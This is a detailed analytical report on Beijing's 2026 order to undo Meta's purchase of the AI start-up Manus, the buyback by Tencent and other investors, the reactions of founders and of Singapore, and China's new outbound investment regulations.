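These are inferences, since the NDRC's notice gave no reasons, but they suggest different precautions. A founder worried about control could accept a minority investment and refuse a takeover. That would not help with provenance, which depends on work the company has already done.

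Kam's comparison with online retail helps explain why Beijing tolerated earlier moves to Singapore. Shein and Temu, a rival shopping platform that lists Dublin as its principal office, still rely on Chinese suppliers, merchants and logistics, which they could not take abroad by changing their headquarters. An AI company's main asset is its ability to do research, and Manus moved much of that ability by relocating about 40 people.

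Dylan Loh, a political scientist at Singapore's Nanyang Technological University (NTU), says in NTU's *China blocks Meta's acquisition of AI firm Manus* (2026) that the aim is to prevent "talent, tech data and capital leakage" in areas such as AI. He adds that Beijing is prepared to "securitise the AI space", meaning to treat AI as a matter of national security.

Talent seems the most convincing of Loh's three kinds of leakage, since the engineers had left and little Chinese data was at stake. The sale was not typical capital flight, because it brought American money to Chinese shareholders, including Tencent, though the founders may have kept their own proceeds abroad. Chang calls the deal an "acquihire", a purchase made as much for a company's staff as for its technology.

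Founders also face similar questions from Washington. Morgan Lewis argues that dissolving Chinese companies, moving staff and leaving the Chinese market do not remove the legal risk, but may shift it from one country to the other or create it in both. The firm adds that when one government claims authority over a relocated company, the other can treat the claim as evidence that the company never really left.

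The American investment rule has its own tests, such as where a company has its headquarters and who owns it, and an order from Beijing does not change their results. But even if an investment is legal, a Chinese claim over the company could put off an American fund, which may worry less about the exact test than about being caught between two governments.

### Whether Manus made avoidable mistakes

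Other analysts thought Singapore could still work for founders who handled the move better than Manus had. In Semafor's *Singapore-washing isn’t over. Manus may have just done it wrong* (2026), Grace Shao, who writes the newsletter AI Proem, describes Singapore-washing as a deliberate strategy that shapes how a company operates and "was not really intended to be a last minute step." Shao considers Manus's hurried departure after the US Treasury inquiry the first sign of trouble.

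Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, was more critical of the sale to Meta. He called it "quite bold" and thought anyone in the business would have known that it risked angering Beijing.

Shao and Chan imply different advice, though they are often grouped together. If Manus's mistake was moving late, founders should leave China earlier. If it was selling quickly, founders who have left should wait before selling, or choose a less provocative buyer than one of the largest American technology companies. Manus moved and sold within eight months, so its case cannot show which mattered more.

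Manus may also have had less choice about the sale than Chan suggests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg, in the article carried by the Miami Herald, that American officials asked whether Communist Party officials had visited Manus's offices and whether its agent used Chinese foundation models. The scrutiny limited the company's attempt to train a smaller model of its own from Chinese open models, and as its costs rose, it had to look for a buyer. If this is right, American pressure had made waiting expensive, and a founder could not avoid the problem just by being more patient.

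Asia Times offers ByteDance as an example of what Beijing accepts. The company keeps its core operations in China while expanding its AI capacity in Malaysia to get around American chip controls. This contradicts Shao's advice, since a company that left China earlier and more completely would look even less like ByteDance. ByteDance is also not an attractive model for a founder who wants to sell in the United States, where it had to give up majority ownership of TikTok's business.

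Singapore's appeal was already under strain before April. Financial Times' *Will Chinese companies still move to Singapore after Manus crackdown?* quotes a commentator named Park, who thought that American scrutiny of companies with Chinese links had already made moving to Singapore a doubtful strategy. Mohan Belani, a technology entrepreneur in Singapore, told Semafor that founders had assumed going through Singapore freed a company from China's requirements, and that the Manus case had shown otherwise. Yinglan Tan, who founded the Singapore venture firm Insignia, said investors now have to ask how both governments would view a particular transaction.

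The route therefore looks narrower but still open. A Chinese founder can probably run a business from Singapore and sell its products abroad. But it has become much riskier to build a company in China, move everything important out, and sell it to an American technology giant a few months later.

### The cost to Chinese entrepreneurs

Graham Webster, who studies geopolitics and technology at Stanford University, argues that the policy will be "a drag on entrepreneurs in China" if they cannot sell their companies to the buyers who want them. He told The New York Times that the Chinese market is huge but has only a fifth of the world's people.

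The objection also matters to founders who would never sell to Meta. Venture investors lose money on most start-ups and depend on a few large sales or stock market listings. If one group of buyers disappears, the successful companies are worth less, and investors have less reason to back the uncertain ones. According to Semafor's *China tech startups feel chilling effect after Beijing blocks Manus sale* (2026), Nikkei found that Chinese-founded companies, including some already abroad, expected fewer cross-border technology deals.

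Homan Yuen of Keymaker VC, a Californian venture firm, thought China might benefit. Yuen expected fewer companies to move to Singapore for American money, and said this could strengthen Chinese technology over time because founders would "continue to build for themselves" and stop trying to sell.

Both could be right about different companies. DeepSeek's first outside funding round attracted interest from Tencent and Alibaba, so the best-known laboratories may manage well without American investors. According to DIGITIMES Asia's *Meta's Manus deal further exacerbates Chinese startups' exodus to Singapore and US*, funding in China reached $16.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026, but investors increasingly favour companies committed to the Chinese market. A start-up like Manus, which built a consumer product for foreigners on other companies' models, would find it harder to raise money in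 China.

An AI founder in China told The New York Times that it was not worth the effort to convince Silicon Valley investors that a business could be separated from China. He said most founders were staying and raising money locally, while others had turned to investors in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and Australia. His complaint was about American investors' suspicion, so founders staying in China is not by itself evidence that Beijing's warning worked.

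### MiroMind's separation of its businesses

MiroMind, an AI start-up, is the clearest case of a company that changed course after hearing from officials. Its founder, Chen Tianqiao, made a fortune in Chinese online games with Shanda, which raised $152 million on Nasdaq in 2004. He has lived abroad for 16 years, first in Singapore and then in California. He has put $100 million into MiroMind, which has more than 60 scientists in cities including Singapore, Tokyo and Seattle.

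Bloomberg's *Chinese billionaire overhauls AI startup after warning on Manus* reports that officials contacted Chen's team in March and warned it not to transfer technology out of China unilaterally. Chen said he settled the matter by describing a system of internal "firewalls". MiroMind would prohibit its Chinese and overseas businesses from sharing information or code and minimize the movement of staff, data and assets between them. Each business would handle its own region.

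The firewalls address the export-control problem that Manus faced, because code that never crosses the border needs no export licence. But engineers on each side cannot use the other side's improvements, so they duplicate work. Chen compared this to "cutting off our own limbs" and called it a necessary compromise.

Chen described all this to Bloomberg before the order of 27 April, so the order did not cause the overhaul. He was responding to officials who had approached him privately while the Manus inquiry was still open. The day after the order, he confirmed that his plans had not changed.

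Chen is the only named source for the conversation, and neither the NDRC nor MOFCOM answered Bloomberg's questions. He also had an interest in showing both governments, and the outside investors he planned to approach later in the year, that he had solved the problem. Kam writes more broadly that Beijing warned "the founders of AI firms" against moving talent, but Chen's is the only named case.

A public dispute may have drawn officials' attention to MiroMind. Dai Jifeng, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing who had partnered with Chen in 2025, left the company and told the Washington Post that MiroMind had tried to force him to move overseas. Chen denied it. People online compared this with Manus's departure, but Bloomberg does not say that the dispute prompted the officials' call.

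MiroMind went further in May, telling users that it would suspend its MiroThinker services in mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau, according to OODA Loop's *Tech billionaire Chen Tianqiao’s MiroMind halts China services after Meta and Manus*. Manus had similarly blocked mainland users ten months earlier.

With the firewalls in place, Chen's overseas researchers can no longer share their work with colleagues in China, and Chinese users have lost the product. Chen said companies "effectively have no choice but to pick a side." The firewalls achieved what the officials who called in March wanted if their aim was to keep technology from leaving China, but the result was disappointing if they also wanted Chen to keep building there.

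### Companies that considered moving their ownership back to China

Other companies responded in the opposite direction, by preparing to bring their ownership onshore. By the end of June the reported changes had reached different stages:

| Company | Reported change | Progress | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiroMind | Separation of Chinese and overseas businesses; suspension of services in China | Carried out, according to the company | Founder's interviews and a notice to users |
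| StepFun | Onshoring | Under way | Unnamed people |
| Moonshot AI | Onshoring | Under consideration | Press reports |
| DeepRoute.ai | Onshoring | Under consideration | Press reports |

StepFun had gone furthest. On 24 April Bloomberg described it as already unwinding its overseas entities. Investors typically exchange their shares in the Cayman parent for shares in the mainland company, and the group cancels any contracts through which the parent controlled the Chinese business. Tax authorities can treat the exchange as a sale, so shareholders may owe tax without having received any cash.

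On 5 May, Semafor, citing The Information, listed StepFun, Moonshot and the self-driving technology developer DeepRoute.ai among companies only "considering" such a change. Bloomberg's account of StepFun is more specific and probably better. Neither outlet reported that any of the three had completed the change.

Moonshot had still not announced a decision by late May, when The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* again described it as considering a return to mainland registration. The choice was awkward because Moonshot was also considering a stock market listing, and such a restructuring could delay listings, according to a summary of The Information's report that Parekh quotes in *AI*.

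These companies seem to have stayed mainly because they wanted to go public, rather than because the Manus case frightened them. Bloomberg's sources said regulators had told some AI and robotics companies, including StepFun, to dismantle their offshore structures if they wanted to list in Hong Kong. StepFun complied, but it would probably have faced the same condition if Meta had never bought Manus.

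The summary that Parekh quotes links the tougher stance on listings to the Manus reversal, but the regulator took that stance before the order. At most, companies may have concluded from the order that the regulator would not relent.

At least three investment firms were also discussing with their founders whether to dismantle offshore entities, according to the article carried by the Miami Herald. The same article mentions that ZhenFund, one of Manus's early backers, had set up separate vehicles for American and other investors in a new fund of about $300 million. This arrangement lets Americans stay out of industries that Washington restricts, so it is a response to American rules and weak evidence of any reaction to Beijing's warning.

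### Founders who start abroad

The founders of some smaller start-ups were considering setting up in Singapore or Silicon Valley "from day one" to obscure their Chinese roots, people familiar with their plans told Bloomberg. They would hire engineers in China only as a low-cost back office. Beijing cannot have wanted its warning to have this effect. DIGITIMES Asia reports that many founders already incorporate overseas at the start so they don't have to disguise a Chinese company later.

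Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, quoted by Forster and Kua, thought founders now had to choose earlier between growing inside China and moving abroad in earnest. The incentive to choose early was already visible in January, when Yang's *China's Probe of Meta's Manus Purchase Sends Startups Scrambling* reported founders' reactions to the first inquiry.

Starting abroad has a legal advantage. If a Singapore company employs the founders and owns the code from the start, no Chinese company ever transfers the code to a foreign one. A later buyer also acquires no Chinese business, unless the start-up has opened a subsidiary in China. The strongest arguments for Beijing's authority over the Manus sale would therefore not apply to such a start-up.

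The back office in China could bring back some of the problem, because engineers there would still write part of the product. Officials could ask the same questions about where it came from, and could treat the work as an export of technical services. Lee interprets Beijing's position to be that a company with Chinese technology, founders or talent remains "strategically Chinese" wherever its owners register it. A founder who wanted to be safe would have to do without the Chinese engineers as well, and lose the cheap labour that made the plan attractive.

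Either version defeats part of Beijing's aim. The warning may keep established companies in China, because officials can reach their offices, staff and code. But founders who haven't yet started a company have little to lose by leaving, and the case gives them a reason to go before they build anything. China would then lose the companies' ownership and tax revenue, and probably much of their research. Browne expects at least some founders to be "heading for the exits" after what happened to Xiao.

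The evidence that founders responded this way is weaker than the reasons for doing so. Bloomberg's sources described founders who were considering a move, and DIGITIMES Asia names no founder or company and gives no numbers. Investors and consultants hear about many plans that founders never carry out, and some earn money advising on such moves. StepFun's onshoring is better evidence that a company changed course than any of these statements, though it is unfinished.

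A count of new companies would help only if it separated founders who left because of Manus from those who would have gone to Singapore anyway for customers, capital or visas. Deterrence is even harder to observe. A founder who dropped a plan to leave China because of the exit bans would not appear in any registry and would have good reason not to tell a reporter.

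## Undoing the sale and the return of Manus as an independent company (May to December 2026)

Meta began separating itself from Manus in early June 2026, about five weeks after the NDRC ordered the parties to undo the sale. By then Meta had owned Manus for five months. Manus's staff were working in Meta's Singapore offices, Meta had built the agent into its advertising systems, and the former shareholders had been paid. Reversing the purchase meant dealing with each of these separately, and some were much easier to undo than others.

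### Staff, systems and software

Meta began by barring Manus and its employees from Meta's internal data systems at the start of June, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). Caixin, citing Bloomberg, reports that Meta was also phasing out its own use of Manus.

Losing access to Meta's systems mattered more to the roughly 100 employees than where they sat, because without it they were in practice working for another company, even if they were still in the same building. It is unclear when they left Meta's offices or formally changed employers.

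The Financial Times' sources said that by July Meta had taken Manus out of its advertising systems and stopped sharing data with it, but that the formal financial reversal was still unfinished. *消息称腾讯洽谈欲成为Manus最大股东* (2026), from the Chinese news site ifeng, summarises their account.

The software is harder to account for. In April the Financial Times had reported that Beijing wanted Meta to stop using Manus's algorithm. Meta could switch off the service, but its engineers had been able to study Manus's methods for five months and would still know whatever they had learned. Nobody has published an independent check of whether Meta kept copies of the code.

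Wendy Chang of MERICS suggested that Meta bought Manus mainly for its people. If so, Meta gave up most of what it had paid for. The reversal returned the team to an independent company in Singapore but did not bring the engineers back to Beijing or Wuhan.

### The user data

On the evening of 11 August, Manus announced that it would return to independent operations and delete some users' data as "part of our separation from Meta". The notice, quoted in Reuters' *AI startup Manus to go independent again as deal with Meta unwinds* (2026), covered data that "certain users" had generated on or after 29 December 2025, the day Meta bought the company. Other users could carry on as normal. Manus attributed the deletion partly to "regulatory requirements in specific jurisdictions", but the South China Morning Post's *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) points out that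 it did not name them.

Manus scheduled the deletion for 23 and 24 August, Singapore time. Affected users would lose access to their accounts for about two days and could restore their data on 25 August, according to China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (Cheng, 2026). China Daily gives 23 August as the day for backups, but the South China Morning Post and Caixin reported that users could start backing up immediately.

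Deleting data and then letting users restore it seems odd. If Manus had wanted to erase all trace of Meta's ownership, allowing this would have defeated the purpose.

A more likely explanation is that a different company became responsible for the data. On 1 September, ifeng reported that Manus had changed its operating entity and that some users had needed to back up and restore their data during the change. Privacy laws in many countries limit how one company can pass personal data to another. If users download their files and upload them again, the old operator does not have to transfer them.

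This would also explain why the deletion affected only some users. The requirement probably didn't come from China, because Manus had blocked mainland users since July 2025. Users who had made a backup could restore it after the restart, and Manus set no deadline.

### Who bought the shares

Meta also needed a buyer. On 19 June, The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026), citing The Information, named Tencent, ZhenFund and HongShan (also known as HSG), three of Manus's early investors, as participants in a $2 billion buyback.

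On 10 July, the Financial Times reported, according to ifeng's summary, that most of the existing investors and Manus's managers were discussing a purchase at the same $2 billion valuation as in Meta's purchase. Tencent would buy the most shares but remain a minority shareholder without control. New investors might join, while Benchmark and some other earlier investors probably would not. TMTPost said the planned purchase would cover all of Manus's shares.

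China Money Network's *Tencent Enters Talks to Become Manus’ Largest Shareholder Amid Beijing’s Order* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report, gives the price as at least $2 billion, though most headlines suggest a more exact figure. None of the companies involved had answered Reuters' questions.

The day after Manus's August announcement, Caixin's *Manus恢复独立公司运营 腾讯等原股东向Meta购回Manus* (2026) quoted a person close to Manus as saying that Tencent, ZhenFund, HongShan and other former major shareholders had bought the shares back for $2 billion. Two days later, *消息称腾讯将从 Meta 手中接下股份，成为 Manus 最大股东* (杨, 2026) relayed a report by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that still described Tencent's purchase as upcoming. No party has published a closing date.

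The same article quotes a source who said in July that regulators were leading the change of ownership, and that investors would pool enough money to replace what Meta had put in so that Meta could leave. If so, the buyback was more a way of carrying out the order than a negotiation between willing parties.

A strict reversal of the sale would have returned the shares to everyone who had sold them, including the American venture firm Benchmark, and the money to Meta. The security review rules require an investor to restore the situation that existed before the deal, when Benchmark owned part of Manus. But the buyback left Benchmark out. Officials seem to have accepted this and may have preferred it, since they had reportedly told other AI companies not to accept American money without approval.

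If Benchmark stayed out, the other buyers had to cover its share. The April 2025 investors' holding was worth up to $300 million at Meta's price, and much of that was probably Benchmark's. Benchmark would have kept its profit but given up any stake in the company's later growth.

The final shareholding is still not public. China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026), a summary of a trade-press article from 1 September, described the ownership as uncertain. The available reports suggest only that Tencent is the largest shareholder, with less than half the company, and that other Chinese investors and possibly the managers hold much of the rest.

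The exact split could affect whether Manus keeps access to Claude, which it could lose under Anthropic's terms if Tencent and other China-based companies together hold more than half of it. Shares that the founders hold personally would not count towards that limit, so even a modest stake for them might keep Manus within it. Chinese citizens' shares do count under the separate American investment rule, and Manus would probably now qualify as Chinese through its ownership alone.

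### What the same price meant for each side

Manus's revenue grew quickly while Meta owned the company. In December 2025, Manus had just over $100 million in annual recurring revenue. The Financial Times' sources said the figure had approached $500 million earlier in 2026. Even if reaching that level took until July, revenue would have grown by an average of about 25% a month.

Meta had therefore paid about 20 times annual recurring revenue. The buyers paid about four times, if Manus could keep all its revenue after leaving Meta. The sources doubted that Manus could keep growing as fast, and it might also lose existing sales. The next table compares the $2 billion price with different amounts of remaining revenue.

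| Annual recurring revenue after the separation | Price as a multiple of revenue |
|---|---|
| $500 million | 4 |
| $250 million | 8 |
| $125 million | 16 |
| $100 million | 20 |

The buyers paid a fifth of the revenue multiple that Meta did, but that comparison makes the price look like a better bargain than it was. Investors pay higher multiples for companies they expect to grow faster, and Manus had just lost access to Meta's customers. Some of the $500 million may also have come from Meta itself. A revenue multiple also doesn't account for costs, and Manus must pay other companies for the models its agent uses.

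Meta gave up any gain by selling Manus at the original price. At ten times revenue, a fairly cautious multiple, Manus would have been worth $5 billion, $3 billion more than Meta reportedly received. But Meta could not have sold to the highest bidder, because it had been ordered to give up Manus and probably needed a buyer that Beijing would accept.

Meta's actual loss was probably much smaller. At an interest rate of 4%, tying up $2 billion for eight months costs about $53 million. Meta also spent an unknown amount on combining the businesses and separating them again. If it had paid $2.5 billion, as Axios estimated, it lost another $500 million. That $500 million is less than 3% of Meta's 2024 revenue from Chinese advertisers, so the company had little financial reason to resist.

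The former shareholders did surprisingly well. A fund that owned 10% of Manus, for example, would have received $200 million in December and paid $200 million in August for the same stake, in a company that now had up to five times the revenue. It would also have had the use of the money in between. The main difficulty would have been raising the cash again if the fund had already distributed it to its own investors.

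The buyback weakens the financial side of Beijing's warning. Before it, an investor considering a similar sale had to fear getting back a damaged company, but Manus's investors may have recovered one worth more than they paid. However, another company might not grow as fast under a foreign owner, and its former shareholders might not have Tencent's money. The buyback also did not reduce the personal risk to founders.

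### The joint venture plan and the company's legal seat

In June, The Business Times also reported that Manus was considering restructuring as a joint venture incorporated in China and owned by Chinese and foreign shareholders. This would have ended the argument over whether Beijing had authority over Manus, because the company would plainly have been Chinese.

In July, however, the Financial Times' sources said Manus would continue to operate independently in Singapore and would not become part of Tencent, and TMTPost reported that a Singapore company would remain the main entity. Accounts of Manus's announcements in August and September do not mention a joint venture, and no reliable report by early December said that one had been formed or formally abandoned.

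Manus could stay in Singapore for now and still end up with a Chinese parent later. Investors supported the buyback partly because they hoped Manus would eventually list in Hong Kong, and the Financial Times' sources said the company might first have to restructure to satisfy Chinese regulators. StepFun was already restructuring for the same reason.

Manus's legal seat now appears to be Singapore, but the evidence is incomplete. China Money Network's September summary calls Manus a Singapore-based company, which describes its headquarters but does not identify who owns the Singapore company or where that owner is registered. Before the sale, the owner was a Cayman Islands parent. ifeng's report on the change of operating entity names neither the old entity nor the new one.

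### The restart and the founders

On 1 September, Manus announced that it had resumed independent operations that day under Xiao Hong, Ji Yichao and Zhang Tao. Caixin reported that the company called itself an independent agent lab and planned products that would fit more deeply into everyday work and take more initiative on users' behalf.

These reports establish who leads Manus but not where the three founders are. As of early December 2026, no official statement or reliable press report has confirmed whether Xiao and Ji can leave China again, or where Zhang is.

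The restart is weak evidence that the restrictions have ended. Xiao and Ji could lead a Singapore company from Beijing by video call, and they had apparently stayed connected to the business during the inquiry. According to ifeng's summary of the Financial Times report, Xiao was among the first outside experts Tencent invited to test an agent built into WeChat. That suggests a close relationship with Tencent, the new largest shareholder, but Xiao could have tested the agent from anywhere.

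Public information does not show whether officials have lifted the restriction on the founders leaving China. No authority published an order when the restriction began, so officials could lift it without an announcement. They had less reason to keep the founders in China once Meta had sold its shares, but they might still want them nearby while Manus settled its ownership or prepared a listing.

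Other founders can use the buyback to estimate the financial cost of a reversed sale, but they must make decisions without knowing whether the travel restriction lasted five months or is still in place.

### What Singapore registration protected

Singapore's government did not comment publicly on the case until 6 July, more than two months after Beijing's order. Chee Hong Tat, the minister for national development and deputy chairman of the central bank, then told a forum that the case involved no breach of Singapore law, so the government had not needed to comment. According to China Economic Review's *Singapore says China did not violate local laws when blocking Meta-Manus deal* (2026), he said Singapore respected the national security considerations of both China and the United States.

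Chee also said that a technology company's home government, acting on its own security concerns, decides whether the company may leave for Singapore, and that Singapore does not.

Chee conceded a good deal to Beijing with that remark. Beijing's order concerned a sale that took place after the move, but Chee answered in terms of permission to leave. He thus treated the sale as part of the departure and China as a home country that still had a say. He did not endorse Beijing's legal claim, since an act can be lawful in Singapore and still rest on a doubtful reading of Chinese law.

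Singapore registration still has legal value. Singapore's courts can enforce contracts and decide who owns a local company's shares, and an NDRC order does not by itself change the country's company register. If Meta had refused to sell, Beijing would have needed another way to make it comply.

But Meta did sell, so nobody tested that protection in court. Beijing's leverage over the founders, the investors and Meta lay outside Singapore, so being based there offers little defence against this kind of pressure. Chee gave no sign that his government would object to such pressure. A founder with no family, investors or business in China would have much less to fear, but few Chinese founders are in that position.

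Singapore has reasons to avoid a confrontation. At the same forum, Chee proposed helping capable Chinese companies expand abroad with Singapore as their regional hub (Tham, 2026, *S’pore, China can deepen collaboration, develop solutions that benefit the world*). That would be difficult if Beijing came to see the city as a refuge from its rules. Ten days later, Joseph Liow, dean of the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy, called the Manus case "symptomatic" of Southeast Asia's fear of being caught between the United States and China. He said Singapore's offer to American and Chinese investors depends on being trusted and neutral (Low, 2026, *Singapore has no choice but to double down on trusted-hub status*).

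Prime Minister Lawrence Wong took a firmer position on 21 November, at the end of a visit to China. He welcomed Chinese companies that used their technology in Singapore and employed Singaporeans, but described abuse of the country's trusted position to get around American export controls as a "real concern". *S’pore welcomes genuine Chinese investments, but not abuse of its trusted position* (Yew, 2026) mentions Manus as another case that had raised worries about Singapore-washing.

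Wong's warning was mainly about advanced chips sold through Singapore to other countries, and Yew does not quote him on Manus. The distinction matters to founders because Manus had moved managers and engineers to Singapore and ran a business there. It could therefore fit much of Wong's description of a welcome investor, yet Singapore would not contest Beijing's order.

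## New rules on taking technology, money and people abroad (May to December 2026)

On 1 June 2026, five weeks after the NDRC ordered the Manus sale undone, China's State Council published the Regulations on Outbound Investment (Order No. 837), a set of general rules on taking money and technology out of the country. The regulations have 34 articles and took effect on 1 July. The NDRC had reversed the sale under a law about foreigners investing in China, which was a poor fit for the purchase of a Singapore company. The new regulations instead govern the Chinese companies and founders who move assets abroad.

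### Who counts as an investor

The State Council defines outbound investment as an investor in China contributing assets or shares, or providing financing or guarantees, and in return directly or indirectly gaining ownership, control or management rights abroad. A Beijing company that transfers its source code to a Singapore company in exchange for shares has therefore invested abroad, even if no money crosses the border.

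Freshfields' *PRC's First Overarching Outbound Investment Regulation* (2026) applies this definition to what it calls the "Singapore wash". In its reading, moving Chinese-made technology into a Cayman or Singapore company is itself an outbound investment, even if the later sale is entirely offshore.

That reading is weaker if the Beijing company gave its code to a sister company with the same founders and received no shares or anything else in return, because it would then be hard to call the Beijing company an investor. Officials could argue instead that the founders were the investors, since they used an asset they controlled to make their own foreign shares more valuable.

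They can make that argument now because the regulations cover "individual residents" as well as companies and other organisations. This is the main extension beyond the NDRC's 2017 measures, which applied only to enterprises. The 2017 measures already covered financing, guarantees and indirect structures, including control through agreements and trusts, although Reed Smith (2026) also describes the coverage of all three as new.

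Many founders of offshore start-ups registered their holdings with the foreign exchange authority under a 2014 rule known as Circular 37. Freshfields points out that this registration covered only foreign exchange and did not fulfil founders' obligations to the NDRC or MOFCOM. The accounting firm EY (2026) warns that founders who never registered may face direct penalties as the detailed rules for individuals come out.

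### A separate security review

Article 15 creates a security review for outbound investment, led by the NDRC and MOFCOM. It lets officials examine what investors in China take abroad and what happens to it afterwards. The foreign investment security review that the NDRC used against Meta is separate and examines what foreigners acquire in China.

The article covers investments that "affect or may affect national security" and the later transfer or disposal of related assets and rights. A founder could therefore face one review when moving technology to Singapore and another when selling the Singapore company. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) concludes that officials may review purely offshore sales and restructurings wherever the companies are registered. Freshfields advises foreign buyers to check how a company's technology left China, because an old restructuring without clearance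 could cause problems for the buyer.

This wording would have made it much easier for officials to argue against the Manus sale, because they would not have had to describe a purchase in Singapore as foreign investment in China. They would still have had to show that the sale disposed of something connected to an earlier outbound investment, which again depends on who owned the code before the move.

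The State Council left the review procedure for later. The regulations do not list the industries that need a review, set a deadline for one, or state whether the parties must apply before closing a deal. In a digest published with Caixin's *China Arms Itself With New Legal Tools to Scruntinize Overseas Investment* (2026), Dai Menghao of the law firm King & Wood Mallesons expects AI, electric vehicles and rare earths to receive close attention. Freshfields suggests that companies in such fields approach officials before announcing a deal.

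Article 28 lets officials order a reversal. If investors refuse to cooperate with a review or ignore its decision, officials can order them to stop the investment and dispose of the shares or assets by a deadline. If the breach endangers national security, officials can also order "necessary measures" to remove its effect.

Forcing investors to sell their shares would do little against founders who had already sold their company to an American buyer, because they would have no shares left. Officials would have to rely on the vaguer power to order necessary measures, or on a review decision requiring the sellers to buy the company back, though the buyer might refuse to sell. Freshfields notes that the penalties do not apply directly to foreign parties, so the older foreign investment review may still be more useful against a buyer like Meta.

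### Engineers, code and data

Under Article 13, investors may not export technology, services or data that China prohibits from leaving, and need permission to export restricted ones. Much of this was already law under MOFCOM's 2014 measures, which prohibited companies from exporting banned technology through overseas investments and required approval for investments in industries that involved exporting restricted technology. The law firm Rajah & Tann concludes that Order No. 837 creates no new export licence and mainly gathers existing duties in one place.

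The more important addition is a list of ways in which technology can leave without anyone sending a file. Investors may not get around the controls by:

- sending technical staff abroad
- organising people to work abroad
- giving technical guidance across the border
- arranging cross-border training

The clause covers relocating engineers only when they take controlled technology with them. A company would need an export licence to send a programmer to Singapore to rebuild a restricted recommendation system from memory, even if the programmer left every laptop and document in Wuhan. It would not need a licence to send the same programmer to work on an ordinary website.

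Article 13 therefore settles an awkward question in the Manus case, whether technology in an engineer's head can count as an export. But it adds nothing to the export catalogue. If Manus's software for planning tasks and calling tools was not in the catalogue in 2025, moving its engineers still would not require an export licence. Officials can, however, use the security review for any investment that may affect national security, including one built on technology that is not on any list.

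Lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons suggest how officials might judge such a case. In *从资本出境到能力出境* (from capital leaving the country to capability leaving it), Ning, Wu and colleagues (2026) advise companies to ask whether the foreign business has gained the ability to run, copy and improve something that depended on people, data and systems in China. That can happen without a transfer of intellectual property or a single large upload. They think the most underestimated risk is the foreign company's long-term remote access to systems in China.

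Manus would probably have met this test by August 2025, when its Singapore business was developing the product without the Chinese offices. "Capability" is the lawyers' term and has no legal force, but it is closer than the export catalogue to what seems to have worried officials about Manus.

Separate laws cover personal information and other sensitive data. According to Freshfields, a company may need a government security assessment, a standard contract filed with regulators, or a certification, depending on the data. Clearance for the investment does not replace any of these.

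### What a breach would cost

Earlier ministry rules relied mainly on corrective orders and the loss of official support, according to Geopolitechs' *The End of "Business Only" Overseas Expansion*. As a State Council regulation, Order No. 837 allows heavier penalties, most based on the size of the investment.

| Breach | Initial penalty | Further penalty | Fine for responsible managers |
|---|---|---|---|
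| Making a prohibited investment | Order to stop and sell; confiscation of illegal gains | Fine of 0.5% to 1% if the investor disobeys | 50,000 to 100,000 yuan |
| Skipping approval or filing, or submitting false papers | Order to correct; confiscation; fine of 0.1% to 0.5% | Order to stop and sell, and fine of 0.5% to 1%, if not corrected | 20,000 to 50,000 yuan |
| Getting clearance by bribery or deception | Loss of clearance; confiscation; fine of 0.1% to 0.5% | Order to stop and sell, and fine of 0.5% to 1%, if already invested | 20,000 to 50,000 yuan |
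| Obstructing or disobeying a security review | Order to correct; confiscation; fine of no stated size | Possible order to sell and investment ban of one to three years | None specified |

For breaches in the first three rows, officials can also refuse an investor's applications for up to three years or ban new outbound investments for one to three years.

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Han Kun, give the maximum fine as 10% of the investment, but the regulations set it at 10 per thousand, or 1%. On a $2 billion investment, the maximum fine would be $20 million rather than $200 million.

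Even $20 million may be too high an estimate of the fine in a case like Manus, because the fine depends on the amount invested, which can differ from the price of a later sale. If a company moved code worth $5 million to Singapore, a 1% fine would be $50,000. The largest fine on an individual manager is under $15,000.

Confiscation could cost a founder far more than the fines. The regulations contain no method for calculating illegal gains, so companies cannot yet estimate the amount in advance, as they can with fines. If officials treated the profit on a later sale as the product of an unapproved transfer, a founder who had received $400 million could lose most of it. Officials might instead count only the gain from the transfer itself, which could be close to nothing.

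Serious breaches can also lead to prosecution under existing criminal law. The ordinary penalties apply to Chinese investors, but Article 25 lets officials restrict the trade, investments and travel of foreigners who endanger China's security or discriminate against its investors. Freshfields warns that a foreign company could face such measures if it stops doing business with a Chinese one to comply with another country's sanctions. Officials told reporters that these powers would not affect normal market transactions.

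### Whether Manus caused the regulations

The dates make it unlikely that Manus was the original cause of the regulations, although the rules fit its case closely. In a joint explanation (2026), the Ministry of Justice, the NDRC and MOFCOM trace the policy to Communist Party meetings starting in July 2024. The State Council's legislative plan for 2025 called for progress on an outbound investment law, and its 2026 plan listed these regulations. The ministries consulted more than 100 government bodies and other organisations over three rounds.

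That work was already under way when Meta bought Manus on 29 December 2025. The State Council approved the regulations at a meeting on 17 April 2026, according to both Freshfields and Reed Smith. That was ten days before the NDRC's order on Manus, so the order cannot explain why the State Council adopted the rules. Premier Li Qiang signed the regulations on 5 May, and the government published them on 1 June.

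Yu Zhiguo of the law firm Zhong Lun also argues in Caixin's digest that the rules were not a response to any single case, citing the several rounds of drafting. Geopolitechs notes that neither the regulations nor the official explanation mentions Manus, but says major Chinese rules have often followed prominent cases that exposed gaps in the law.

Other disputes also gave Beijing reasons to act. China Daily's *New rules to protect overseas investments* (2026) cites the Dutch government's intervention at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker, and a Panamanian court ruling that cancelled a Hong Kong company's contract for two ports. These cases explain the rules' articles on protecting investors abroad and responding to foreign restrictions, which have little to do with start-ups moving to Singapore.

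Beijing had decided to write the regulations before Meta made its offer for Manus, but the case may have hurried them or influenced particular clauses. Officials began investigating the sale in early January, more than three months before the State Council approved the text, and the passages on engineers working abroad and on later sales of foreign assets closely match the case. The ministries describe consultations with invited bodies and do not mention a public draft, so outsiders cannot check whether these clauses were written before or after the sale.

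### Travel approvals for AI staff

Six days before the regulations appeared, Bloomberg reported that Chinese agencies had begun restricting foreign travel by leading AI specialists at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek (carried by ThePrint as *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent at firms like Alibaba*, 2026). Bloomberg's unnamed sources said some founders, researchers and executives now needed official approval before going abroad.

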